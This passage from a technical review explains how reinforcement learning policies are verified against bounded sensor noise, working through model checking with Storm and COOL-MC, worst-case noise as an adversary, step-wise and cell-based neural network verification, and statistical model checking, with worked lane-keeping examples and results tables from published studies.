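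Both fell as the noise increased. A third measure, "resilience", seemed to improve. It scores how closely a robot keeps to a low-risk route, but only on successful missions. Dong and colleagues suggest that more noise turned the worst routes into crashes, which removed them from the average. Any measure calculated only from successful runs can mislead in this way.

The computation on the five-state chain is exact, but the chain only approximates the robot. Grouping the car's positions by distance to the kerb lost nothing, because positions 1 and 3 have the same probabilities of crashing, staying off-centre and returning to the centre. But a robot driving towards a wall 1.5 metres away is in more danger than one driving away from it at the same distance, and the chain treats them alike. Dong and colleagues checked that the results settled after about 300 runs, which limits the sampling error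 but not the error from grouping. They did not compute confidence intervals.

The result also depends on how they model the mission's length, and the average length alone is not enough to determine it. They let the mission end with a fixed probability at each step, chosen to match the average length of the test runs. For the lane-keeping car with all off-by-two errors, the probability of a crash is 0.56 if the trip ends with probability 1/100 at each step, which gives an average of 100 steps, and 0.72 if the trip lasts exactly 100 steps. The first figure is lower because many of the random trips are short, and the extra risk on the long ones doesn't make up for this.

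## Checking against worst-case noise

These calculations need error probabilities, but often only a bound ε on the sensor's error is known. A model checker can still compute the highest and lowest probability of φ over all noise within that bound.

### Noise as the decision-maker

Researchers first did this for rewards. In 2020, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* fixed a policy and computed its lowest expected reward from an equation with a minimum over the permitted readings:

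V(s) = min { Σₐ π(a | o) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)] : o in B(s) }

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. The standard equation for an optimal policy has the same form, with a maximum over actions instead. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) applies the idea to safety costs. It describes an "adversary MDP" in which choosing an action means choosing a false reading, and a large penalty rules out readings beyond the bound. The paper looks for the noise that maximizes cost and also for the noise that maximizes reward, which someone watching only the reward would be least likely to notice.

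Later in 2022, Gross and colleagues carried the idea over to temporal logic. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from s₀.
2. In each state s, feed the policy every reading whose chosen feature is within ε of the truth, and collect the resulting actions in a set Ω(s).
3. Add every state that the world can reach under an action in Ω(s), and repeat from step 2 for the new states.
4. Pass the finished model to Storm, which computes Pmax(φ) and Pmin(φ).

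COOL-MC builds its chains in the same way but follows only one action per state. Here the result is an MDP if Ω(s) contains more than one action for some state s, and the noise determines which of them is taken. As before, readings that lead to the same action share one choice.

The policy is (ε, α)-robust, as defined earlier, if |P*(φ) − P₀(φ)| ≤ α, where P* is Pmax if φ is an unwanted event and Pmin if φ is a wanted one.

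For the car under off-by-one noise, Ω(1) = {right, stay} and Ω(3) = {stay, left}, so no choice leads to a kerb and Pmax of a crash is 0. The policy is (1, 0)-robust. Under off-by-two noise, two consecutive readings of 3 are enough to crash the car. Pmax is 1, so the policy isn't (2, α)-robust for any α below 1.

| Probability of a crash | Random noise | Worst-case noise (Pmax) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one, ever | 0 | 0 |
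| Off-by-two, within 2 steps | 0.015 | 1 |
| Off-by-two, within 100 steps | 0.717 | 1 |
| Off-by-two, ever | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of noise give the same answers in the first and last rows. The answers differ when the question has a deadline, because worst-case noise can do in two steps what takes random noise 80 steps on average.

The construction assumes a deterministic policy. If a policy picks actions at random, each choice in the MDP must be a probability distribution π(· | o), one for each permitted reading o. If the choices were single actions instead, the noise would also determine which action is sampled. A policy that steers towards the kerb once in a thousand steps would then look as if noise could make it do so every time.

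### How a model checker finds the worst noise

Let x(s) be the highest probability of a crash from state s. Crashed states have x = 1, and elsewhere

x(s) = max { Σ T(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) : a in Ω(s) }

These equations can have several solutions. Under off-by-one noise, they are x(1) = max{x(1), x(2)}, x(2) = max{x(1), x(2), x(3)} and x(3) = max{x(2), x(3)}. Setting all three values to 0 or all three to 1 solves them. The correct answer is the smallest solution, here 0, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their tutorial on these algorithms.

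A model checker can find the states with x = 0 by ignoring probabilities and searching backwards from the crash. It starts with the set {0, 4} and repeatedly adds every state from which some permitted action might lead into the set. With off-by-one noise it adds nothing, so positions 1, 2 and 3 are all safe. With off-by-two noise it adds positions 1 and 3 in the first round and position 2 in the second.

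For the remaining states, the usual method is value iteration, which computes the highest probability of a crash within n steps for increasing n. It can handle large models. Forejt and colleagues report that it took 17 seconds for a network protocol with 1.87 million states. A model with only 166,016 states took over six minutes because it needed 70,681 iterations.

Value iteration approaches Pmax from below, so if the event is a crash, stopping early underestimates the danger. The computation usually stops once a round changes no value by more than some threshold, but the remaining error can be larger than that threshold. In one of the tutorial's examples, a threshold of 0.001 gives 0.7485 when the correct value is 0.75, an error of 0.0015. Linear programming can give exact answers, but it doesn't scale to large models.

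### When the noise needs a memory

For plain reachability, such as "the car eventually crashes", worst-case noise can be modeled without memory or random choices. Forejt and colleagues note that some fixed choice in each state always attains Pmax, and the same holds for Pmin. The chance of a crash from position 1 depends only on what happens next, so a reading that is worst on the first visit is also worst on every later visit.

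Picking that reading takes a little care. Under off-by-two noise, x is 1 at positions 1, 2 and 3, so "stay" seems as bad as "left" at the centre, but noise that always makes the car stay there never crashes it. The algorithm avoids this mistake by changing its choice in a state only when the new choice is strictly worse for the car.

Other formulas can need noise with memory. One example is the earlier formula F left-side ∧ F right-side under off-by-one noise. If the sensor always gives the same reading at the centre, the car either stays there or always leaves in the same direction, so it never visits both sides. Noise with memory can give a reading of 1 first, which sends the car right, and then a reading of 3 once the car has returned, so the formula holds with probability 1. Choosing between the two readings at random also works eventually, but if the car must visit both sides within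 three steps, it succeeds with probability at most 0.5.

The remedy is again to run an automaton alongside the model. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker describe the product with the automaton as an MDP in which a fixed choice for each pair of a state and an automaton state is enough. The counterparts of a Markov chain's bottom components are end components, which are sets of states where the choices can keep the run forever. Position 1 alone is an end component because a reading of 2 keeps the car there, which is why Pmin(G F centre) was 0. The model checker computes Pmax(φ) as the highest probability of reaching an end component that satisfies φ, and gets the lowest probability from Pmin(φ) = 1 − Pmax(¬φ).

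A policy with a deadline also needs memory, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a robot that has three steps to reach a goal. If it reaches a certain grid cell after one step, going east is best and succeeds with probability 0.9. If it reaches the same cell after two steps, the eastern route is too long, so it should go west.

Gross and colleagues (2022) define an attack as a fixed function that turns each state into one reading, but Storm's Pmax also covers noise that depends on past states and readings. The two definitions give the same worst-case probability for plain reachability. For queries with a deadline or a more complex formula, Pmax may be higher than any fixed function can achieve. It is still a valid upper bound, so a low Pmax still indicates robustness to these attacks.

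Several of the paper's "PCTL queries" are in fact such complex formulas. In one of the environments a taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel, and one query is

P(fuel ≥ 4 U G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass))

In words, the fuel stays at 4 or more until the taxi starts driving around forever with a passenger on board, having finished only one job. PCTL would require a P in front of the G. Four of the paper's ten queries combine temporal operators in this way, which makes them LTL formulas inside a single P. Adding the missing P would change the meaning, because in an MDP, P≥1[G …] holds in a state only if the passenger stays on board under all permitted noise, including no noise. The original query checks whether some noise can keep the passenger on board.

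### The 2022 experiments

Gross and colleagues trained their policies with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Their environments were the taxi, a collision-avoidance game, an electricity grid, a stock market and a simplified version of the video game Freeway. They used Freeway only to compare their measure of a feature's importance with an earlier one based on rewards, and the two gave similar results.

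In the other four environments they compared three kinds of noise. The first is the exact worst case for errors in one chosen feature. The second is a targeted attack of their own on the same feature. The third is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on neural networks. FGSM calculates how each input affects the network's loss (the error that training minimizes) and shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases it. The table gives the increase in the probability of an unwanted event:

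| Unwanted event | Feature with the error | ε | Exact worst case | Targeted attack | FGSM on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | "done" flag | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | an obstacle's position | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
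| Bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Testing with attacks would have missed most of the risk in three of these rows. Under FGSM attacks, the taxi never runs out of fuel with a passenger on board, yet errors of up to 2 in the fuel reading can make this happen every time. This failure requires some correct decisions, since the taxi must first find and pick up a passenger. FGSM is designed to disrupt every decision, so the taxi never picks one up.

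In a sixth test, all three methods gave 0 for the taxi driving around forever without a passenger, but only the exact check proves that no error in the "done" flag can cause this. In the three remaining tests, all about the taxi running out of fuel, every method reached 1.00.

The worst-case probability of 0.44 shows that the outcome still depends on randomness in the environment. With a deterministic policy and environment, Pmax would be 1 if the noise could force the event and 0 otherwise.

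In two rows, FGSM did more damage than the worst case found by the exact check. This is possible because the exact check covers errors in only one feature, while FGSM changes the whole observation.

The figures for collisions and blackouts also contain a mistake. The paper gives noise-free probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and worst cases of 0.87 and 0.97. Both increases should be 0.77, but the paper prints 0.86 and 0.95. A probability of 0.2 can't even increase by 0.95. Noise-free probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would fit the other numbers, so perhaps someone misplaced a decimal point. The worst cases are alarming either way, since they don't depend on the noise-free values.

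The exact checks took between 2 and 65 seconds on a laptop-class computer and were often faster than the targeted attack. They are limited more by memory than by time. An attack fixes one reading per state and so produces a Markov chain, but the exact check has to store every branch that some error could cause. Gross and colleagues therefore recommend their attack for larger models. When the exact check fits in memory, it also finds the most damaging action for each state, and hence a reading that causes it.

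### Retraining against one kind of error

Gross and colleagues then tried to repair the taxi policy by training it for 5,000 more episodes while attacking the "done" flag. The impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacking any other feature rose to 1. The retrained policy is worse overall unless the "done" flag is the only feature that can be wrong.

Even the improvement is less certain than it looks, because the 0 comes from the same targeted attack used in training. Before retraining, the exact worst case was 0.44, more than twice what this attack found, and the paper doesn't report the exact worst case for the retrained policy. A sensible procedure would be to repeat the exact check for every feature after each round of retraining.

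*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* also finds that, in most environments, training on attacked observations either makes learning unstable or adds little robustness against strong attacks. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, one earlier attempt raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5.

The paper's alternative is to penalize the policy during training whenever a permitted reading would change its action probabilities. A theorem justifies this. Let D be the largest difference, over all states and permitted readings, between the action distributions with and without the error, measured by total variation distance (the most by which the probability of any set of actions can differ). Then noise lowers the expected reward from any state by at most

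2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · Rmax · D

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward. As a guarantee, this bound is very weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, but the bound is 19,802 · D. It says something new only if D is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem helps only if noise never changes an action at all. The penalty can still be useful in training. Policies trained with it resisted strong attacks much better, and in a number of environments they also did better without any attack.

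### Larger systems, one attack at a time

A follow-up study, *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023), applied model checking to teams of agents. It checked only the chain produced by one attack, FGSM with a bound of 0.1, rather than the full worst case. This let the method handle a factory-scheduling problem with 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, while the chains for the trained agents without an attack had at most about 12,000 states.

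The attack raised the factory's probability of bankruptcy from 0.004 to 0.1, and the probability that at least one train would fail to arrive from 0.01 to 0.1. Denoisers, neural networks meant to remove the noise before the agents see the observation, restored both probabilities to their original values. In a third environment, the dining philosophers problem, agents share forks and must avoid starving or grabbing the same fork. The attack raised the probability of failure there from 0 to 1, and so did using the denoiser without an attack.

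These results don't cover other attacks of the same size. The noise is also poorly suited to the models, whose features are all whole numbers. If the networks receive those numbers unscaled, rounding is enough to remove an error of 0.1, and no denoiser is needed.

### What the sepsis study checked

Recent work with COOL-MC has mostly not addressed worst-case noise. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, February 2026) studies a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, has 717 states and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The policy reads 47 features, such as vital signs and blood values.

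Gross checked the policy with accurate observations. The policy reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model, where the lowest is 0.633. The paper mentions checks with perturbed observations as something COOL-MC can do and as future work, but reports none. The March 2026 *COOL-MC* study of blood platelet stocks also lists them only as an additional capability.

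The policy picks one of the 25 treatments in each state whatever the readings are, so the noisy policy is among those covered by the published minimum survival probability of 0.633. Observation error of any size therefore cannot push survival in this model below 0.633. How close a realistic error could bring it to that figure is unknown.

Another part of the study amounts to a test of faulty readings. To find out which features matter, Gross deleted features from the network and recomputed the survival probability. Setting all of an input's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as a sensor that is stuck at zero. By far the most damaging deletion was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours, which was also the most important feature in 93.4% of states by a second measure. The policy seems to base each dose mainly on the last one. A worst-case check could start with errors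 in that record. (The model is a benchmark for learning algorithms, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.)

### Is worst-case noise too hostile?

Worst-case checking judges a policy by the readings an adversary would pick, which may seem absurd because sensor errors are not deliberate. For the off-by-two car, it raises the probability of crashing within two steps from 0.015 to 1. A company that rejected every policy with a high Pmax would reject some that are adequate in practice.

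*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* argues for this approach because sensing errors can be catastrophic and fixed reading probabilities cannot express a worst case. It also argues for limiting the noise, because the problem can become trivial if any reading is possible in any state. B(s) should therefore contain only readings close to the true state, such as those within a sensor's known error.

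For reachability, a better reply is that a fixed choice in each state is enough to produce the worst noise, so that noise is a table that assigns one reading to each state. A sensor with a systematic error is also such a table. If a loose bracket makes the camera from earlier always read 2 too high, the car crashes in two steps, which is as bad as anything an adversary could do.

Other tables are less believable, such as one in which the sensor reads too high in some states and too low in their neighbours, always in the most harmful direction. An engineer can look at the table that the model checker returns and judge whether a real sensor might behave like that. The engineer needs to do this only when Pmax is high, since a Pmax of 0 holds for every pattern of errors within the bound.

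If the worst case seems too harsh, one can limit how often errors occur as well as how large they are. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* cites earlier attacks restricted to a subset of the time steps. Modeling such a limit in a model checker only requires adding a counter to the state for the number of errors left. Suppose the car's sensor is exact except for at most k errors of size up to 2. The car survives isolated errors, as shown earlier, so the highest crash probability is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. If errors of size 1 are unlimited, a single error of size 2 is enough to cause a crash.

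## Neural policies with large or continuous inputs

The exact worst-case check queries the policy at every permitted reading in every state. A camera or laser scanner rules this out, because its readings are far too many to list. Researchers therefore either reason about whole regions of readings at once or test a limited number of runs. The main methods differ in what a favourable result covers:

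| Method | What a favourable result covers |
|---|---|
| Step-wise verification | One decision, for every reading in a region |
| Abstraction by cells | Whole runs, under all noise within the bound |
| Statistical model checking | Whole runs, under noise with known probabilities, at a stated confidence level |
| Search for failures | Only the runs tried |

### Checking one decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call a check "step-wise" if it examines a single decision and ignores what happens afterwards. Given the policy's network, a region of possible readings and a set of unsafe outputs, the check determines whether any reading in the region leads to an unsafe output. In their example, a robot with a laser scanner has an obstacle straight ahead. The region contains every reading within ε of the accurate one,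 and an output is unsafe if "forward" gets the highest score.

To apply this to the car, let its position be any number between 0 and 4, with a crash at 0 or below and at 4 or above. A move left or right still covers a distance of 1. The policy goes right if the reading is below 1.5, goes left if it is above 2.5, and otherwise stays, which agrees with the original policy at whole numbers. Suppose a small network decides when to go left by computing

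z = 1 − ReLU(3 − o) + ReLU(2 − o)

Here ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise, and the car goes left if z > 0.5. At position 1, going left would crash the car. If the sensor error is at most 1, the reading there can be anything from 0 to 2, so the car could crash if z exceeds 0.5 anywhere in that range.

One approach is constraint solving. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and the network is linear for each combination of these states. The solver searches the combinations for a reading that gives z > 0.5, and returns either such a reading or a proof that none exists. This network has only four combinations, while one with 128 ReLUs has 2¹²⁸. Solvers can skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard.

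The other approach, bound propagation, is faster but less precise. It works out the range of each part of the network in turn. For readings from 0 to 2, ReLU(3 − o) lies between 1 and 3 and ReLU(2 − o) lies between 0 and 2, so z lies between −2 and 2. This range is inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of 0.5. The actual value of z is 0 for all these readings. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same reading.

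Splitting the region tightens the bounds. On a piece of width w, the same calculation puts z between −w and w, so four pieces of width 0.5 are enough to prove that the car never goes left. This is a simple form of branch and bound, which can need exponentially many pieces in the worst case. Linear relaxation avoids some of the splitting by expressing each neuron in terms of the reading o. Here both ReLUs are active on the whole range, so z = 1 − (3 − o) + (2 − o) = 0 and the proof needs no splitting. If a ReLU could be either active or off, the method would enclose it between straight lines, and the bounds would become loose again.

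Marzari and colleagues compare tools for checking whether a policy's individual decisions are robust to sensor noise. The policies choose between discrete actions in aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying (Dubin's rejoin), balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. Many tools took similar times on one standard collision-avoidance test, but on the reinforcement learning tasks, tools based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

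The survey also compares methods that map the whole region of readings where a policy acts unsafely. An exact method took 6,352 seconds on a collision-avoidance policy called VCAS. The approximate methods were much faster but found only part of the region:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
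| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

A map that covers three quarters of the unsafe readings is useful for retraining a policy, but it can't be used to certify that the readings outside it are safe.

### Safe decisions, unsafe runs

A policy can pass a step-wise check in every state and still crash. Go back to whole-number positions and off-by-one noise, where the lane-keeping policy never steers left at position 1 or right at position 3. Now suppose the steering has a delay. An action changes the car's sideways speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the new speed moves the car only on the following step. The policy still obeys the same rule, but a single wrong reading now crashes the car:

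| Step | Position | Sideways speed | Reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | stay |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | left |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | crashed | |

The crash is unavoidable by step 2, even though the policy picks the sensible action there. Marzari and colleagues warn more generally that a policy robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors compound.

Step-wise checks prove G safe if they establish an invariant. An invariant is a set of states that includes the starting state and no crashed states, and that the system cannot leave under any action the noise can cause. Without the delay, positions 1, 2 and 3 form an invariant, so the rule about steering is enough. With the delay, whether the car can leave these positions also depends on its speed, which the rule doesn't cover.

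### From single decisions to whole runs

To check whole runs, one can use bounds on the network to build a finite decision process:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, called cells.
2. Widen each cell c by ε on every side, so that it contains every reading the policy could receive there. Bound the network over the widened cell, and let A(c) be the set of actions that the bounds cannot rule out.
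3. For each action in A(c), compute a region that contains every possible next state, and list the cells that this region overlaps.
4. Let a model checker find the highest probability of a crash, with an adversary choosing both the action and the next cell.

If the world is random, for example because a motor sometimes fails, step 3 is repeated for each outcome w, which has probability p(w). Let Mₖ(c) be the computed probability of a crash within k steps from cell c. If c contains a crashed state, Mₖ(c) = 1. Otherwise M₀(c) = 0 and

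Mₖ₊₁(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ p(w) · max Mₖ(c′)

where the sum runs over the outcomes w, and the inner maximum is over the cells c′ that overlap the region for c, a and w.

**The computed probability is an upper bound.** Suppose the policy is deterministic and memoryless. If the true state s is in cell c, then under any noise within ε, the probability of a crash within k steps is at most Mₖ(c). The proof is by induction on k.

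- *Zero steps.* The crash probability is 1 if s is a crashed state and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, c contains a crashed state, so M₀(c) = 1 too.
- *One more step.* Assume the claim holds for k steps. If c contains a crashed state, then Mₖ₊₁(c) = 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let o be the reading that the noise produces. It lies in the widened cell, so the action π(o) is in A(c). For each outcome w, the next state lies in the computed region, and therefore in some cell c′ that overlaps it. By assumption, the probability of a crash in the remaining k steps is at most Mₖ(c′), and so at most the inner maximum. Averaging over the outcomes gives at most the sum for π(o), which is at most Mₖ₊₁(c). If the noise picks o at random, the crash probability is an average of such values, so the same bound applies.

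The noise can depend on the entire past, since the assumption covers all noise from the next step onwards. A low Mₖ is therefore a strong guarantee, but a high Mₖ is inconclusive because the danger may exist only in the approximation.

### When the cells are too coarse

The approximation can fail badly, as the continuous car shows. Suppose the car starts at position 2 and its sensor error is at most 1. It can move left only from positions above 1.5, so it always ends a left move above 0.5. By symmetry, it always ends a right move below 3.5, so it never crashes.

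If the road is divided into cells of width 1, each including its left end but not its right, the car starts in the cell from 2 to 3. The bounds allow it to move left into the cell from 1 to 2, and then into the cell from 0 to 1, which contains the kerb. The computed probability of a crash within two steps is therefore 1, although the true probability is 0.

The mistake happens in the cell from 1 to 2. A car at 1.9 can get a sensor reading of 2.9 and go left, but it ends up at 0.9, clear of the kerb. A car at 1 would hit the kerb by going left, but its sensor can't read high enough to make it do so. The cell combines the first car's reading with the second car's position. Cells of width 0.5 separate the two cars, and the computed probability falls to 0.

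Shrinking the cells increases their number more when there are more state variables. Halving the cell width in every direction doubles the number of cells for this car but multiplies it by 16 for a cart-pole, which has four variables. For a task with two variables and noisy camera images, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) used 1,008 cells and took about 300 seconds to build a model with error rates estimated from data.

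### MOSAIC

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines these ideas in MOSAIC, a method for neural policies in random environments. MOSAIC divides a box of states until the network picks the same action throughout each piece. It then moves each piece separately and keeps the result as a new box, without rounding it to a fixed grid. For the continuous car, a similar split would send only the positions above 1.5 to the left, and they would end up between 0.5 and 1, clear of the kerb.

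The randomness in their experiments comes not from sensors but from faulty actuators, which apply each action twice with probability 0.2. Their upper-bound theorem has the same form as the one above, but their policy always sees the true state. They trained networks with three layers of 64 neurons to balance a pendulum and a cart-pole, and bounded the probability of failure within seven steps.

The decision process had up to about 160,000 states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart-pole. Refining the pendulum's boxes 50 times raised its count to about 225,000 and revealed more starting states with a low risk of failure. The computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole. Seven steps is a very short horizon, equal to 0.14 seconds at the cart-pole's usual time step of 0.02 seconds. New boxes can appear at every step, so the computation grows quickly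 as the horizon lengthens.

### Sensor noise over unlimited time

A year later, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) did include bounded sensor noise and aimed to prove safety for unlimited time. This part of the thesis uses no probabilities. The method starts from the set of initial states and repeatedly computes a region containing all possible next states. If every new region eventually lies inside the earlier ones, and none contains a crash, the regions together form an invariant and the system is safe forever.

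Each region comes from an optimization problem that includes both the network and the environment, with the sensor error as another unknown. For example, the solver finds the car's largest possible speed at the next step, over all current states and all errors within the bound that lead the network to choose a given action. Solving for everything together preserves the connection between a state and its readings. Bacci also tried working out from the network alone which readings lead to which action, then inserting these ranges into a model of the environment, but that version failed for every agent.

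The shape of the regions also matters. In the cruise-control task, an agent must follow another car without hitting it. Suppose the leading car is between 100 and 110 metres along the road, the agent's car is between 90 and 100, and the gap is at least 5 metres. A rectangle records only the two ranges, so it includes the case where both cars are at 100 metres. Octagons can record the gap, but they also record the cars' positions, which keep increasing, so the regions never repeat. Bacci designed a shape for this task that records the gap and ignores the positions.

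| Task | Sensor error | Agents proved safe within 300 s | Average time for these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (rectangles) | none | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | none | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control | up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s time step | none | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s time step | none | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The sensor error in the third row is at most 5 centimetres in the gap and 0.05 metres per second in the speed. Bacci concludes that only a few agents remained safe with this error. That would be surprising, because the error is small and the cars start 30 to 50 metres apart. The method gives no answer if its regions overlap with crash states or it runs out of time, so some of the other 17 agents may be safe too. The result still shows that even slight noise can make a proof much harder to find.

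### Neural agents with memory

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, its memory, from one step to the next. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify such networks against LTL formulas whose atomic propositions are linear inequalities. The environment can move to any of several next states, and the formula must hold whichever one follows. Each observation is an exact function of the environment's state, but the method could still handle bounded sensor noise. The state would include both the original state x and an error e, which could take any value within the bound at each step, and the observation would be x + e. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments have other sources of uncertainty, such as wind and unknown starting positions.

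Memory makes loose bounds worse, because the looseness accumulates. In one of their examples, a network reads two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step and updates a stored value z, initially 0:

zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁)

The first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Bound propagation treats the two as independent, so its upper limit on z rises by 1 at every step, and after three steps it can no longer prove that z ≤ 2. An exact encoding that links the variables of all the steps does prove it, but takes longer to solve. Hosseini and colleagues use the faster bound propagation to determine which ReLUs must be active or inactive, then pass the simplified problem to an exact solver.

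They applied this to a lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, asking whether its tilt would be within a limit a given number of steps ahead. The times below are for a limit of π/30:

| Steps ahead | Unrolling into a network without memory | Exact encoding alone | With fast bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

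Formulas that cover a fixed number of steps are decidable, so the method always gives an answer if it runs long enough. For an unlimited number of steps the problem is undecidable, and the method searches for an invariant that it may never find. It proved that a cart-pole policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. For a policy with a single layer of 32 neurons, one angle limit took 41 seconds and two others timed out after 10,000 seconds.

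Another difficulty is that bounds on the memory can include states that no actual history produces. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore samples memory states by running the policy, so its result holds only at a confidence level.

### Checking a simpler policy instead

Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, replace the network with a policy that assigns one action to each small box of the state space. They query the network at five random points in a box and accept an action if the network chooses it at four or more of them. Otherwise, they sample again. If the actions are continuous, they take the average. They then compute which boxes can follow which and pass the result to Spot, a tool for checking LTL.

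The extracted policies earned about as much reward as the original networks over 500 episodes. The size of the network also hardly affects the verification time. For a car that must climb a hill, the check took 2,567 seconds with layers of 16 neurons and 2,574 seconds with layers of 200. The number of boxes matters much more:

| System | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill, two formulas | 1.2 million | about 2,690 s each | both proved |
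| Pendulum, two formulas | 728 | 5–6 s each | one proved |
| Four cars in a row | 9,721 | 154 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 1 million (the limit) | 2,731 s | proved for 24 steps only |

The unproved pendulum formula requires that whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity eventually becomes positive. Jin and colleagues attribute the failed proof to false paths that the approximation added.

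These proofs cover the extracted policy but not the network it came from. Suppose the network takes a different action in a tenth of some box. The first five samples will still lead to the majority action being chosen with probability 0.92, and the proof will then not cover the other action. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the machine runs the extracted policy. Jin and colleagues don't model sensor noise, but adding it would be fairly simple. The readings within ε of a box fall into a limited set of nearby boxes, so the checker could look up their actions without analysing a network.

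The results of these multi-step methods are hard to compare because the methods use different tasks, time limits and sources of uncertainty. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for multi-step verification, and their overview of tools lists only three multi-step entries but more than a dozen step-wise ones.

### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

If the error probabilities are known, one can use statistical model checking, which simulates many independent runs and counts how often the policy satisfies the formula. It needs no access to the network's internals, and the number of runs required does not grow with the number of features or the size of the memory. For example, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which queries a trained policy for each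 action while simulating a formal model of a driving game.

The result is an interval with a confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as claimed, whatever that probability is. For an interval of ±h at confidence level 1 − δ, the Okamoto bound gives a sufficient number of runs:

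k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²)

Under Hoeffding's bound, estimating P(G≤100 safe) to within 0.01 at 95% confidence requires ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, can be much narrower than the Okamoto bound's when failures are rare. If 1,000 runs include no crash, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash probability is 0 to 0.0037 at 95% confidence, whereas the Okamoto bound allows an error of 0.043. Even so, showing that a crash probability is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million runs without a crash.

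Many existing tools use unsound intervals. The Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation, has zero width if no run fails, so it implies that failure is impossible. Under random off-by-two noise, the original lane-keeping car crashes within two steps with probability 0.015. A sample of 50 runs has a 47% chance of including no crash, so a "95%" Wald interval would exclude the true probability at least 47% of the time. Sampling until the interval is narrow enough can also make a sound method unsound, because the results determine when sampling stops.

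The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the worst noise within a bound or for mistakes in the noise model, such as treating persistent errors as independent.

### Searching for the smallest failure

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* looks directly for runs that violate the specification, using two nested searches. The outer search proposes a change to the simulator's parameters, and the inner one looks for a run with a negative STL margin. The outer search then uses the results to look for smaller changes that still cause a violation. Each search ran for up to 100 steps, so one attempt required up to 10,000 simulations.

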